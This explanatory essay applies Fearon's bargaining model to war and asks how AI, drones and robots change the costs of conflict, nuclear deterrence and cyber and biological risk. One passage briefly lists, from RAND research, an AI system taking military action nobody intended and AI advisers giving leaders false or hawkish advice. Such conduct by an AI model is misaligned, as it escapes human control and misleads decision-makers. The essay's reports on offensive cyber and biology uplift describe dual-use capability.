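# Settling conflicts between powerful states and groups without war as AI and robotics advance

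## What are the alternatives to war, and why do rivals sometimes fight anyway?

States can settle disputes peacefully through negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration or a court ruling. They have used these methods for well over a century in disputes over borders, waterways, fishing rights and shot-down airliners. But they still fight, and Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) cites a count showing more active state-based conflicts (those in which at least one side is a government) than at any time since the Second World War. That same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that negotiated settlements were becoming harder to reach and maintain (*Summon Spirit of Compromise to Peacefully Settle Disputes*).

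Advanced AI and robotics may change how much rivals lose by fighting a war, and how easily they can reach a bargain instead. People often treat these effects as one. Judging either requires knowing what the alternatives to war are, and why governments sometimes fight even though they stand to lose by it.

### The methods in Article 33

The United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, requires member states to settle their international disputes peacefully. Article 33 lists the methods, which the parties to any dispute that could endanger international peace must try first. The methods differ mainly in who makes the final decision.

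| Method | What happens | Who decides | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The parties talk to each other directly | The parties | Only if they sign an agreement |
| Enquiry | A commission or a single investigator establishes disputed facts | The parties, once they have the report | No, unless they agree otherwise |
| Mediation | A third party helps the talks along and may suggest terms | The parties | Only if they sign an agreement |
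| Conciliation | A commission studies the whole dispute and proposes terms | The parties | Only if they accept the terms |
| Arbitration | Judges whom the parties choose hear this one dispute | The arbitrators | Yes |
| Judicial settlement | A standing court, such as the International Court of Justice, hears the case | The court's judges | Yes |
| Regional bodies | An organisation such as the Organization of American States takes up the dispute | Depends on the body's rules | Depends on the body's rules |

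Article 33 ends with "other peaceful means of their own choice", so states may combine these methods or invent new ones. The most important distinction in practice is between diplomatic and legal means. University of London teaching materials on international courts explain that parties can reject any proposal made in negotiation, enquiry, mediation or conciliation, but the decisions of arbitrators and judges are binding.

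The United Nations' *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992) says that negotiation settles most disputes, and that states like it because they control every phase and nobody else takes part. For disagreements about facts, the 1907 Hague Convention recommended commissions of enquiry, but only in disputes "involving neither honour nor essential interests", which leaves out much of what states fight over. Britain and Russia had already used such a commission in a serious dispute, the Dogger Bank incident of 1904, when Russian warships fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea. The UN General Assembly created a Panel for Inquiry and Conciliation in 1949, but nobody had used it by the time the handbook appeared. Guterres would like to see more fact-finding today because, he argues, the Security Council's members often split over what is happening.

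According to Lapidoth's *Some Reflections on Peaceful Means for the Settlement of Inter-State Disputes*, states must settle their disputes peacefully but don't have to use any particular method unless they have agreed to it. A 2018 speech from the United Nations legal office traces this freedom to the principle of consent. A government can therefore refuse mediation, then arbitration, then a court, and still claim to be seeking a peaceful settlement.

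The Security Council can put limited pressure on states to settle a dispute peacefully. It may investigate the dispute, call on the parties to use the Article 33 methods and recommend terms. Parties who fail to settle a dangerous dispute must refer it to the Council. These mechanisms have support, at least in the abstract. In July 2025 the Council's fifteen members voted unanimously for *Security Council resolution 2788 (2025)*, on strengthening them.

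### The ban on force, and what deterrence leaves open

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids member states to use or threaten force against the territory or independence of any state. There are two main exceptions. First, a state may defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs. It must report its actions to the Security Council immediately, and may defend itself only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Second, the Council may authorise force if it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and judges that sanctions and other measures short of force would not be enough. Regional organisations need the Council's authorisation before they take enforcement action.

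The UN General Assembly made explicit in its 1982 Manila Declaration that neither a dispute nor the failure of talks or any other settlement procedure entitles a state to use force.

Many rivals are at peace without having settled their dispute. Each deters the other by making an attack look likely to do the attacker more harm than good. Suppose two states claim the same island, and one garrisons it so heavily that the other dares not land. They avoid war, but the dispute remains and the first state has to keep paying for the garrison. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that this expense can itself become a reason to fight. A state that expects to pay for deterrence indefinitely may prefer to attack once, even at the risk of heavy losses, to try to remove the threat for good. A lasting settlement would remove that reason to attack and much of the need for the garrison.

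### Why a deal should exist

The central question of *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is why two sides fight when they could agree on a war's likely result and avoid the losses. Fearon argues that war is always wasteful in hindsight, because both sides would have been better off reaching the same outcome without fighting. Leaders know beforehand that war will bring losses, so something must be stopping them from making a deal.

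Fearon's model is small. States A and B both want a prize worth 1, say a piece of territory. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB. War is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. If the two states instead agree that A gets a share x and B gets the rest, both do better than by fighting whenever

p − cA < x < p + cB

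If the prize is worth 100, A has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, then war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A should accept any share above 50, and B should accept any share above 30, which leaves A less than 70. Both sides therefore do better than war with any split that gives A between 50 and 70. This set of deals is the bargaining range, and its width, 20, equals the total that the two sides would lose by fighting.

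A more destructive war widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. If war would do 20 worth of damage to each side, the range runs from 40 to 80. This supports the hope that terrible weapons will make for peace, but only in part, because the two sides still have to agree on one deal and keep it.

Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what each side stands to gain, so a government that values the prize highly has low costs in his sense even if it expects heavy casualties. The costs of the same war can therefore be high for one government and low for its neighbour.

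Two familiar explanations of war look weaker under this model. Expecting to gain more than it loses does not explain why a state fights, because a deal may offer it more. In the example, A expects a net gain of 50 from war but would get 55 from a negotiated deal. The lack of a world government to stop wars is also only a partial explanation, because it does not explain why two governments would pass up a bargain that both prefer.

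The result rests on three assumptions. The first is that there is some true chance of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The second is that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their states for its own sake, though Fearon allowed that Hitler may have been an exception. The third is that the prize can be divided finely enough for some split to fall within the range that both sides prefer to war.

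### Private information

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to hide or exaggerate. Fearon's main example of private information about strength is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. In negotiations over Korea and Manchuria through 1903, Russia made no real concessions because its leaders were almost certain they would win a war and thought Japan would not dare attack. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own largely untested army.

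Suppose Russia was 90% confident of winning, and the costs of war are still 10 each out of 100. Russia then holds out for at least 80 and Japan for at least 40, which adds up to 120, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. If they had shared what they knew and agreed on the odds, there would again have been a range of deals that both could accept. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said its army was good, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

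Rivals can also agree about who would win and still end up at war, because neither knows how much the other minds fighting. In the first example, A might not know whether the harm war would do to B is 10 or 30. B would accept a demand of just under 70 either way. It would accept a demand of just under 90 if the harm is 30, but would fight if it is 10, and war is worth only 50 to A. If A thinks the higher figure is more likely than not, the larger demand gives A more on average, so A can run a serious risk of war without making a mistake.

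B could declare that it would lose little in a war, but a state that would lose a lot would declare the same thing, so its rival learns nothing. Rivals believe signals that a bluffing state would be reluctant to send, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or making a public promise that would humiliate the leader who broke it. Some of those signals make war more likely. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning changed little in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

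What the rivals are hiding from each other matters a great deal. If they agree on the odds of winning and hide only their costs of fighting, a mediator can propose dividing what is in dispute in proportion to their strength. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a split of 60 to rival A and 40 to rival B. Whatever their costs are, war is worth less than 60 to A and less than 40 to B, so both should accept, and neither has to reveal anything.

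Secrets about military strength make peace much harder to guarantee. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace if the costs of war are low and either side can walk away from a deal. A strong state needs a bigger share to stay out of the war, and a weak one will pretend to be strong to get it. An outsider can sometimes secure peace by subsidising the deal. The proof covers only wars with low costs, so this is one case where making war costlier might help prevent it.

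### Commitment problems

A commitment problem arises when a deal better than war fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and nobody could prevent that. The two sides may then fight even if they know everything about each other.

In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Giving them up would have been a small loss for Finland compared with a war against the Soviet Union. The Finns refused, largely because they believed Stalin would use the stronger position to demand more, as he had just done in the Baltic states, and he could not make a believable promise not to. The Winter War followed, though Fearon thinks both governments clearly wanted to avoid it. He says only that this commitment problem may have caused the war or contributed to it, and notes that bluffing and secrecy also hindered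 the talks.

Surprise attack creates the same difficulty. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. In the running example, suppose A wins 75% of the time if it strikes first and only 45% of the time if B does. A will now refrain from attacking only for a share of at least 65, while B will refrain only if A's share is no more than 55. No share meets both conditions, so no deal would hold, even though both sides would still prefer some deals to war. Fearon doubted that this logic often causes a war by itself, because the powers of 1914 had lived for years with the same weapons and the same temptation to strike first. More plausibly, a first-strike advantage narrows the range of deals that would hold and makes every other obstacle worse.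 A rival whose power is growing poses a related problem, because it cannot commit now to not using its greater strength later.

The Article 33 methods do not solve this problem on their own. A mediator can find terms and a court can declare them, but someone still has to make the stronger party keep them. In a third-party guarantee, an outside power takes on that role by promising to protect the parties or punish whoever breaks the settlement, but its promise also has to be believable.

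More openness does not always favour peace. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. The British government was unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions to find out. The more it learned, the surer it became that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler. Secrets are also a poor explanation of why long civil wars continue, even if they may have started them. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, seventy lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually have an accurate idea of each other's strength and determination.

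### Prizes that nobody can divide

Indivisibility means that the parties cannot split or share the prize, so no available outcome falls inside the bargaining range. For example, a dispute over which prince should take the throne of Spain set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, and only one prince could hold that throne.

Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could lead to war, but doubted that this explains much. Governments can add money to a deal, or concessions on another matter. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals could even take turns or draw lots. Convention and domestic politics ruled out alternating kings in the 1870 dispute over the Spanish throne, and they also prevent governments from sharing most other prizes they declare indivisible.

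Powell took the argument further and concluded that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. War over an indivisible prize is like a lottery in which both sides also suffer losses from fighting. In the example, A has a 60% chance of winning the whole prize but loses 10 by fighting. The two states could instead hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the war. A's expected result would rise from 50 to 60 and B's from 30 to 40, without dividing the prize. But the loser of the draw could still go to war, which prevents such a deal. Powell compares the states to firms that prefer binding arbitration to an expensive lawsuit. Arbitration is worth having only if the loser cannot ignore the ruling and sue anyway.

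This seems right for islands and thrones but is less convincing for holy places. Baliga and Sjöström cite work on sacred sites where each side finds anything short of complete control unacceptable, and they add that pride or ideology can lead people to reject a coin toss as well as a compromise. People who think that gambling for a shrine desecrates it would see a fair draw as no better than war, even if someone could enforce the result. The model doesn't cover such cases, and it is hard to say how many there are, because calling a claim sacred is also a good bargaining tactic.

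### Leaders who misjudge, or who do not pay

So far we have assumed that states calculate well and act on behalf of everyone in them. But real leaders misjudge their chances, some want glory, and many send other people to die. *The puzzle of war*, an introduction to Fearon's model for non-specialists, lists irrational leaders and "unreasonable" preferences as causes of war, alongside secrets and broken promises.

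Fearon set these causes aside to see what other causes remained, not because he thought them minor. He thought it very important in practice that leaders can enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. The paper also contains evidence against its own account of disagreements about relative strength. A leader who reasoned as the model requires would take an opponent's firmness as a sign that the opponent was stronger than expected, and would become less confident of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, which suggests that overconfidence about military odds owes more to ordinary bad judgement than to secret information.

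A self-serving ruler may choose war even when a settlement would be better for the country. Suppose A's ruler bears none of the war's cost of 10 and expects personal glory worth 12 from fighting. War is still worth 50 to the country, but it is worth 72 to the ruler, who makes the decision. B will concede no more than 70, so the ruler prefers war to any settlement B would accept.

The objection therefore limits what the model can explain, since the model gives no way to work out how many wars come from secrecy or distrust and how many from vanity. Fearon also conceded that secrecy and the lack of an enforcer are constant features of world politics, so they cannot on their own explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. In the model's defence, an analyst who knows why a bargain ought to exist can look for what is blocking it in a particular dispute, and different obstacles call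 for different remedies. B could not win over the ruler in the example with a better offer, because B has nothing above 70 to give. But a parliament, an army or an outside power might still make a settlement possible by ensuring that the ruler would suffer personal consequences for going to war.

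## Do AI and robots make war more costly or easier to start?

AI and robots can make war both more destructive and easier to start, because the people who decide to start a war are rarely the ones who suffer most from it. Drones have made the fighting in Ukraine deadlier, but they also let a commander take an enemy trench without sending in soldiers. Whether a new weapon makes war easier to start therefore depends less on how much it destroys than on whose losses it increases or reduces.

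In the running example, A has a 60% chance of winning. If each side would lose 10 by fighting, the bargaining range is 50–70. If new weapons raise those losses to 20 each, the range widens to 40–80. If robots instead cut A's losses from 10 to 2 and leave B's unchanged, war is worth 58 to A and the range narrows to 58–70. If robots cut both sides' losses to 2, the range shrinks to 58–62.

In all these cases, there are still deals that both sides would prefer to war, but the existing arrangement may no longer be one of them. If A holds 55, it used to do better by keeping that than by fighting. With losses of only 2, it now does better by fighting, and B must concede at least 3 more to keep the peace. B may refuse because it does not know how little A would now lose in a war, or because it expects A to demand more later.

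### What drones have cost in Ukraine

Ukraine's Defence Ministry said that its drones had killed or seriously wounded more than 320,000 Russian soldiers in 2026 by mid-November (UA.News, *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck*, 2026). In September, drones caused 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian casualties listed by the General Staff, or about 70% (Kyiv Independent, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). These figures all come from Ukraine, whose units earn points for verified kills and exchange them for equipment. This gives them a reason to overcount, though the ministry says it has video of every hit. Latvia's intelligence service attributes 70–80% of both sides' casualties to drones (Dagens, *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*).

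Drones are cheap weapons. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the military branch that specialises in drones, reported that it spent an average of $1,050 for each Russian soldier it killed or wounded in autumn 2026 (UNIAN, *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record*, 2026). Human pilots fly these missions, so Ukraine provides better evidence about large numbers of cheap robots than about autonomous weapons. AI has mainly helped with aiming. Kirichenko (2025) reports that it raised the accuracy of small first-person-view drones from 30–50% to around 80%.

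Low prices matter because numbers can beat quality. Burdette and colleagues (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, advise the US military to use AI in ways that take advantage of large numbers. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable* describes one of their calculations, in which 950 simple drones defeat 300 superior aircraft. The best-known model of this kind, Lanchester's square law, calculates a force's strength by multiplying the quality of each weapon by the square of the number of weapons. The drones outnumber the aircraft by a little over three to one, so under this law each aircraft would have to be about ten times as good as a drone to make the fight even. A poor country that can build drones in large numbers could therefore make an invasion expensive for a rich one.

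Drones have so far made it harder to take ground. They can find and hit almost anything that moves within about 20 kilometres of the front, and Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. The Latvian service concluded that drones make a strategic breakthrough less likely for either side. Fearon expects AI in general to favour the defender too. He argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that better surveillance and targeting hurt attackers more, because they have to leave cover and cross open ground.

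Yet these losses have not produced a settlement. *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (Lidovky.cz, 2026) reported a NATO official's estimate that since the start of 2026 Russia had lost 455,000 killed and wounded and recruited about 415,000, the first time that recruits have failed to replace losses. The official added that Moscow accepts increasing losses for shrinking gains of land. A government can keep fighting despite such losses if it values its goal highly enough, or if the people who choose the war do not suffer the losses themselves.

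The war also killed at least 2,957 civilians in Ukraine in the first ten months of 2026 and injured 17,218, an increase of 63% on 2025, according to UN monitors' figures in Interfax-Ukraine's *UN: Russia launches some of most intense daytime attacks on Kyiv* (2026). Drones caused only some of these casualties. In October, long-range missiles and drones together caused more than half of the civilian casualties, short-range drones 19%, and glide bombs, which aircraft drop from a distance, 18%. Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026) reported that attacks on energy infrastructure that month also led to rolling blackouts.

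Even a strong air defence lets some weapons through if enough of them arrive together. On one night in June, Russia launched 656 long-range drones and 73 missiles. Ukrainian authorities counted 33 drones, about one in twenty, and 33 missiles that struck targets (Interfax-Ukraine, *Civilian casualty figures in 2026 are approximately 20% higher*, 2026). The attack killed at least 22 civilians.

Most of this damage falls on Ukraine, the country Russia invaded. Some now falls on Russia, where Ukrainian drones have struck targets more than 2,500 kilometres away, including in the Siberian city of Tyumen. Damage in Russia may discourage a future attacker more than the same damage in Kyiv would.

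### AI-enabled cyberattack

AI could also make war more destructive by disabling the computer systems that civilian life depends on. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its specialists had spent five months building. The network has strong defences, and its builders left no deliberate way in. The AI starts on a connected machine without login details and has to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems.

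OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the cybersecurity simulation in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in all 11 it was able to finish, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both successful models did original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools.

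The attack was easier in the test than it would usually be in real life. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a faulty router setting let the models reach internal systems sooner than the designers intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). AISI thinks that models with similar abilities may be free to download in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* (2026). Attackers could then run them without a company's safeguards or monitoring.

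Crippling a country would be much harder. Zero Energy imitates a company's computers, not a power grid, and a wartime attacker would have to defeat many different systems while people fought to restore them. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that cyberattacks have never disabled an entire society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had every reason to use its full capabilities. That record is reassuring, but it predates the Astra models. Smaller disruptions are already happening. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) mentions an AI-powered hack that disabled some of the UK welfare department's online services for days.

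Fearon suggests that cyberattack might also discourage war, because generals who suspect that an enemy has penetrated their systems cannot be sure that any complicated operation will work. If both sides have this worry, it could be a mild force for peace. But if only one side can penetrate its enemy's systems and clean its own, it has more reason to attack.

### Mass destruction by small groups

Fearon expects AI's most worrying effects on security to come from individuals and small groups, because AI might help them make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. A state considering using a pathogen has to fear retaliation and the infection of its own people, but these fears may not stop a terrorist. Fearon writes that if AI gave everyone the ability to build and release a deadly, highly infectious germ, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

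AI appears to be making some of the skills needed to build a biological weapon easier to acquire. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, advanced models helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been beyond them, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience screened more than 1,100 AI tools for biology. They examined 57 of the most advanced in detail and rated 13 as a high priority for reducing risk. Many of the riskiest tools are fully open source. These findings about what the tools can do don't show how likely a successful attack is, and making a weapon involves much more than laboratory technique.

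The danger that terrorists will release a pathogen could make the world much worse without giving two hostile governments any more reason to settle. If terrorists are equally likely to attack whether or not A and B fight, the threat doesn't add to the harm A and B would suffer from war, and the bargaining range doesn't change. The range would widen only if war made such attacks more likely, for example because B's sympathisers would then target A's cities. Fearon thinks the United States and China could still both gain by cooperating to keep such capabilities away from terrorists, though he expects this to be extremely difficult because the technology has so many legitimate uses.

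### Fighting with fewer soldiers at risk

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most were supply runs through areas where enemy drones have made ordinary vehicles too vulnerable. Robots have also begun to take ground. In April, President Zelenskyy said that drones and ground robots had captured an enemy position without infantry or Ukrainian casualties. News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) reported that Ukrainian troops near Kupiansk cleared a fortified Russian position in the same way in early May.

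Drone crews are much safer than the people they attack. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces had 82 soldiers killed in one autumn, and by their own count they killed or wounded 50,289 Russians in the same period. This comparison makes drone warfare look safer than it is because it leaves out losses among the infantry still at the front.

Ukraine is defending itself, so these savings did not lead it to start a war. But a government deciding whether to attack may face less opposition from voters, parliament and soldiers' families if few of its own soldiers are likely to die. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a thesis written in 2023 and published by RAND in 2026, models two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. It identifies three ways autonomous weapons could make war more likely: they may improve the attacker's chances, reduce the economic cost of fighting and increase the political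 benefits. None of these effects is certain, and each would raise the likelihood of war only marginally.

The same thesis tested whether robots would make the public more willing to go to war. In a hypothetical scenario, robotic technology had no significant effect on the Russian public's support for a military intervention, and moral arguments had the greatest influence. This counts against the idea that people automatically approve of a war once machines do the fighting, but the result comes from one scenario in one country. Imagined casualties may also affect people less than real ones.

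American survey experiments suggest that support for autonomous weapons depends on the circumstances. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that these experiments often use terrorists as the target, which may inflate approval, and that almost all of them survey only Americans. Support for killing a terrorist leader is also a poor guide to support for invading a neighbour, because someone who accepts a robotic strike on a militant camp may well object to a robotic army crossing a border.

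Saving soldiers can also help deter an attack. If a rival doubts that the United States would keep a promise to defend a small ally, robots that make it cheaper to mobilise make the promise more believable. The RAND thesis therefore recommends that the United States focus on improving its chances of winning and lowering its mobilisation costs, rather than on reducing the economic costs of fighting.

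A war that begins with few losses may still be hard to end. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that relying on unmanned forces could put civilians at greater risk, separate military action from its political purpose and make wars harder to stop. It cites the American general Matthew Ridgway, who feared in the 1950s that the appeal of fighting from the air and sea could lead to a loss of control on the ground that only large numbers of infantry could reverse. If that is right, a leader may choose war because early losses look low, then face further losses later.

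### Six routes from AI to war

Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examined how AI could cause a major war. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, which RAND summarises, treats less costly aggression as only one of six possible routes. The others involve different obstacles to a bargain.

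| Route to war | What it would change in the bargaining example |
|---|---|
| AI gives a state a military or economic advantage that it wants to exploit | A's chance of winning rises, so A demands more |
| A state attacks to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage | B fears that A will break today's deal once it is stronger |
| AI lowers the human and material costs of aggression | A's losses fall and the range narrows |
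| Economic upheaval leads rulers to deflect public anger abroad | A's ruler gains personally from war |
| An AI system takes military action that nobody intended | Fighting begins before anyone has weighed the costs |
| AI advisers give leaders false or hawkish advice | One or both sides misjudge the odds |

A shift in the balance of power moves the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, whereas smaller losses from fighting narrow it. If AI raises A's chance of winning from 60% to 75%, and each side still loses 10 by fighting, the range moves from 50–70 to 65–85. Peace is still possible, but B must give up more to keep it.

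The four researchers think none of these routes is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage attacks, and institutions and human oversight provide further protection. This is a reasonable reading of great-power history, but it is less reassuring for a small country without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally. The losses an attacker expects to suffer may be the main deterrent to attacking such a country.

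There are also good reasons to doubt that losses would stay low in a war against a capable opponent. Weisiger argues that even a perfect strategist cannot remove chance, because an intelligent enemy avoids being predictable. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a deception, and if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they might have cut off the attacking army. Weisiger writes that even if an AI found the best strategy available, that strategy would still be a gamble.

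New weapons also provoke countermeasures. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming systems and simple netting. They destroy each other's equipment so quickly that even an army with advanced AI would be limited by how fast its factories could replace its machines. Winning battles may also fail to produce the political result a country wants. The United States defeated the armies of Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the kind of government it wanted on either country. These problems make an easy victory unlikely, but a leader who does not understand them may still expect one.

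### Can AI remove the threat of nuclear retaliation?

An attacker that spares its soldiers by sending robots can still lose its cities to nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a far smaller economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon argues that advanced AI will not change this. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before they were launched, or stop practically every one that survived.

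Destroying all of a country's nuclear weapons would mean finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. If a country kept 200 weapons in separate places, and an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 200 would be only about 13%. The attacker also could not be sure of the 99%, since no one can rehearse such an operation against a real enemy.

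The defender can also make its weapons harder to find by adding decoys or moving the weapons at random. A more intelligent machine would still lack the information needed to find them, just as it could not predict a coin toss that a general makes in private. Cyberattacks would be difficult too, because states already keep much of their nuclear equipment disconnected from outside networks and could isolate it more thoroughly. Even a successful attack on communications would have only temporary effects, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

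A near-perfect missile shield faces similar problems. Missiles can change course unpredictably and travel with many decoys. Even if a shield worked, a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities or release underwater drones near the enemy's ports. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

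The blogger pimpale replies in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that neither the strike nor the shield has to be perfect if an attacker uses both. The United States has only 44 interceptors, with an accuracy of about 55%, but AI might make them cheap enough to add thousands more on the ground and around 100,000 in space. If the attacker in the example destroys each weapon with 99% probability, adding a shield that stops 95% of the survivors raises the chance that nothing gets through from 13% to about 90%. But the attacker would still run a one-in-ten risk of losing at least one city. The calculation also assumes that every surviving weapon arrives by missile, and that rivals do nothing while 100,000 interceptors go into orbit.

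Mueller and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage raise a harder objection in the same volume as Fearon's chapter. A state may strike first because it believes its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, even if the rival could not do so. Fearon partly agrees. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but worries that mutual fear could become dangerous in a severe crisis and that an arms race to restore deterrence would carry its own risks. His technical case explains why a disarming attack would be foolish, but frightened leaders might not recognise this.

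Nuclear weapons also protect only some territory. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the issue has an advantage. A state may doubt that its rival would take that risk over a remote island or borderland. Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he expects AI to help some states seize this kind of territory.

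### When destruction rises but the attacker loses less

Suppose that A attacks a country without nuclear weapons, using robots for most of the fighting. A's losses fall from 10 to 2, while bombing and cyberattacks raise B's losses from 10 to 20. Their combined losses rise from 20 to 22, so war is a worse way to settle the dispute overall. But the bargaining range now runs from 58 to 80, so A will fight if offered less than 58, when it used to accept 50.

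The extra destruction gives B, not A, more reason to avoid war, and B would now give up as much as 80 to escape an attack. Peace then depends on B making concessions in time and on A keeping its word afterwards. If B instead uses cheap drones to raise A's losses to 20, while its own remain at 10, the range is 40–70 and A has good reason to leave B alone. The total destruction from a war and the attacker's losses can therefore move in opposite directions, and the attacker's own expected losses are what restrain an attack.

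## Did earlier advances in weapons lead states to settle disputes peacefully?

Frightening new weapons have often led governments to create or propose institutions for keeping the peace, but fear alone has rarely made governments use them in the most important disputes. The clearest example is from before 1914, when a widely discussed book described the coming war with some accuracy and the great powers still went to war.

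### Bloch's war of trenches and famine

The Warsaw banker Jan Bloch argued in *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899) that a war between great powers would now ruin the winners as well as the losers. He had in mind above all a war between France and Russia on one side and Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy on the other. He did not extend the argument to colonial campaigns or small wars.

Bloch's reasoning starts with the rifle. A soldier of the late 1890s could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, and with smokeless powder, smoke no longer gave away his position. Bloch also cited experts who rated French artillery at least 116 times as deadly as in 1870. Troops could survive such fire only by digging in, which gave the defender a huge advantage. By the estimates Bloch used, 100 men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action while they crossed 300 yards of open ground.

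Bloch expected armies that could not reach each other to settle into a stalemate, and the war would then depend on which country could keep supplying its troops. He predicted that about ten million men would be under arms. Feeding them would cost £4 million a day, or £1.46 billion a year, more than the total cost of all Europe's wars from Waterloo to 1878. Mobilisation would also take workers off the farms and trains away from carrying food, and Germany already relied on imports for 102 days of its bread each year. Bloch thought famine, bankruptcy and revolution would decide the outcome, so states could fight such a war only "at the price of suicide". He compared war to a court that ruins both parties and can no longer reach a verdict.

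Bloch made a rough version of Fearon's argument almost a century before him. He calculated that buying the freedom of everyone enslaved in the United States, at £200 per person, would have cost £160 million, compared with about £1 billion for the Civil War. His figure covers only 800,000 people, but the 1860 census counted nearly four million enslaved people. Freeing all of them at that price would have cost about £790 million, still less than the war. But a cheaper alternative works only if both sides accept it, and the slave states that had stayed in the Union turned down Lincoln's offer of compensation in 1862.

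### What the Hague Conference adopted

Bloch's work helped persuade Tsar Nicholas II to back an international peace conference, according to *Failure of Imagination?* (Farrugia, 2013). Twenty-six governments sent delegates to The Hague in May 1899. Bloch attended as an observer and lobbied for disarmament and an arbitration court (Janiak-Jasińska, 2014, *Bloch, Jan Gotlib*).

Russia's main aim was to limit the growth of armaments, but the delegates failed to do so. The *Final Act Of the International Peace Conference* contains only a unanimous opinion that restricting military spending was "extremely desirable", and a wish that governments would study the possibility. The conference did adopt three conventions, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, land warfare and the treatment of casualties at sea. It also adopted declarations against explosives dropped from balloons, shells designed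 to spread poison gas, and bullets that expand in the body.

Governments gave up little by accepting the weapons bans. The balloon ban lasted only five years, as an article on Econlib notes, and nobody could yet steer a balloon well enough to make it a useful bomber. The gas ban covered only projectiles, so it did not apply to the chlorine that Germany released from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915. Armies on both sides later fired gas shells despite the ban.

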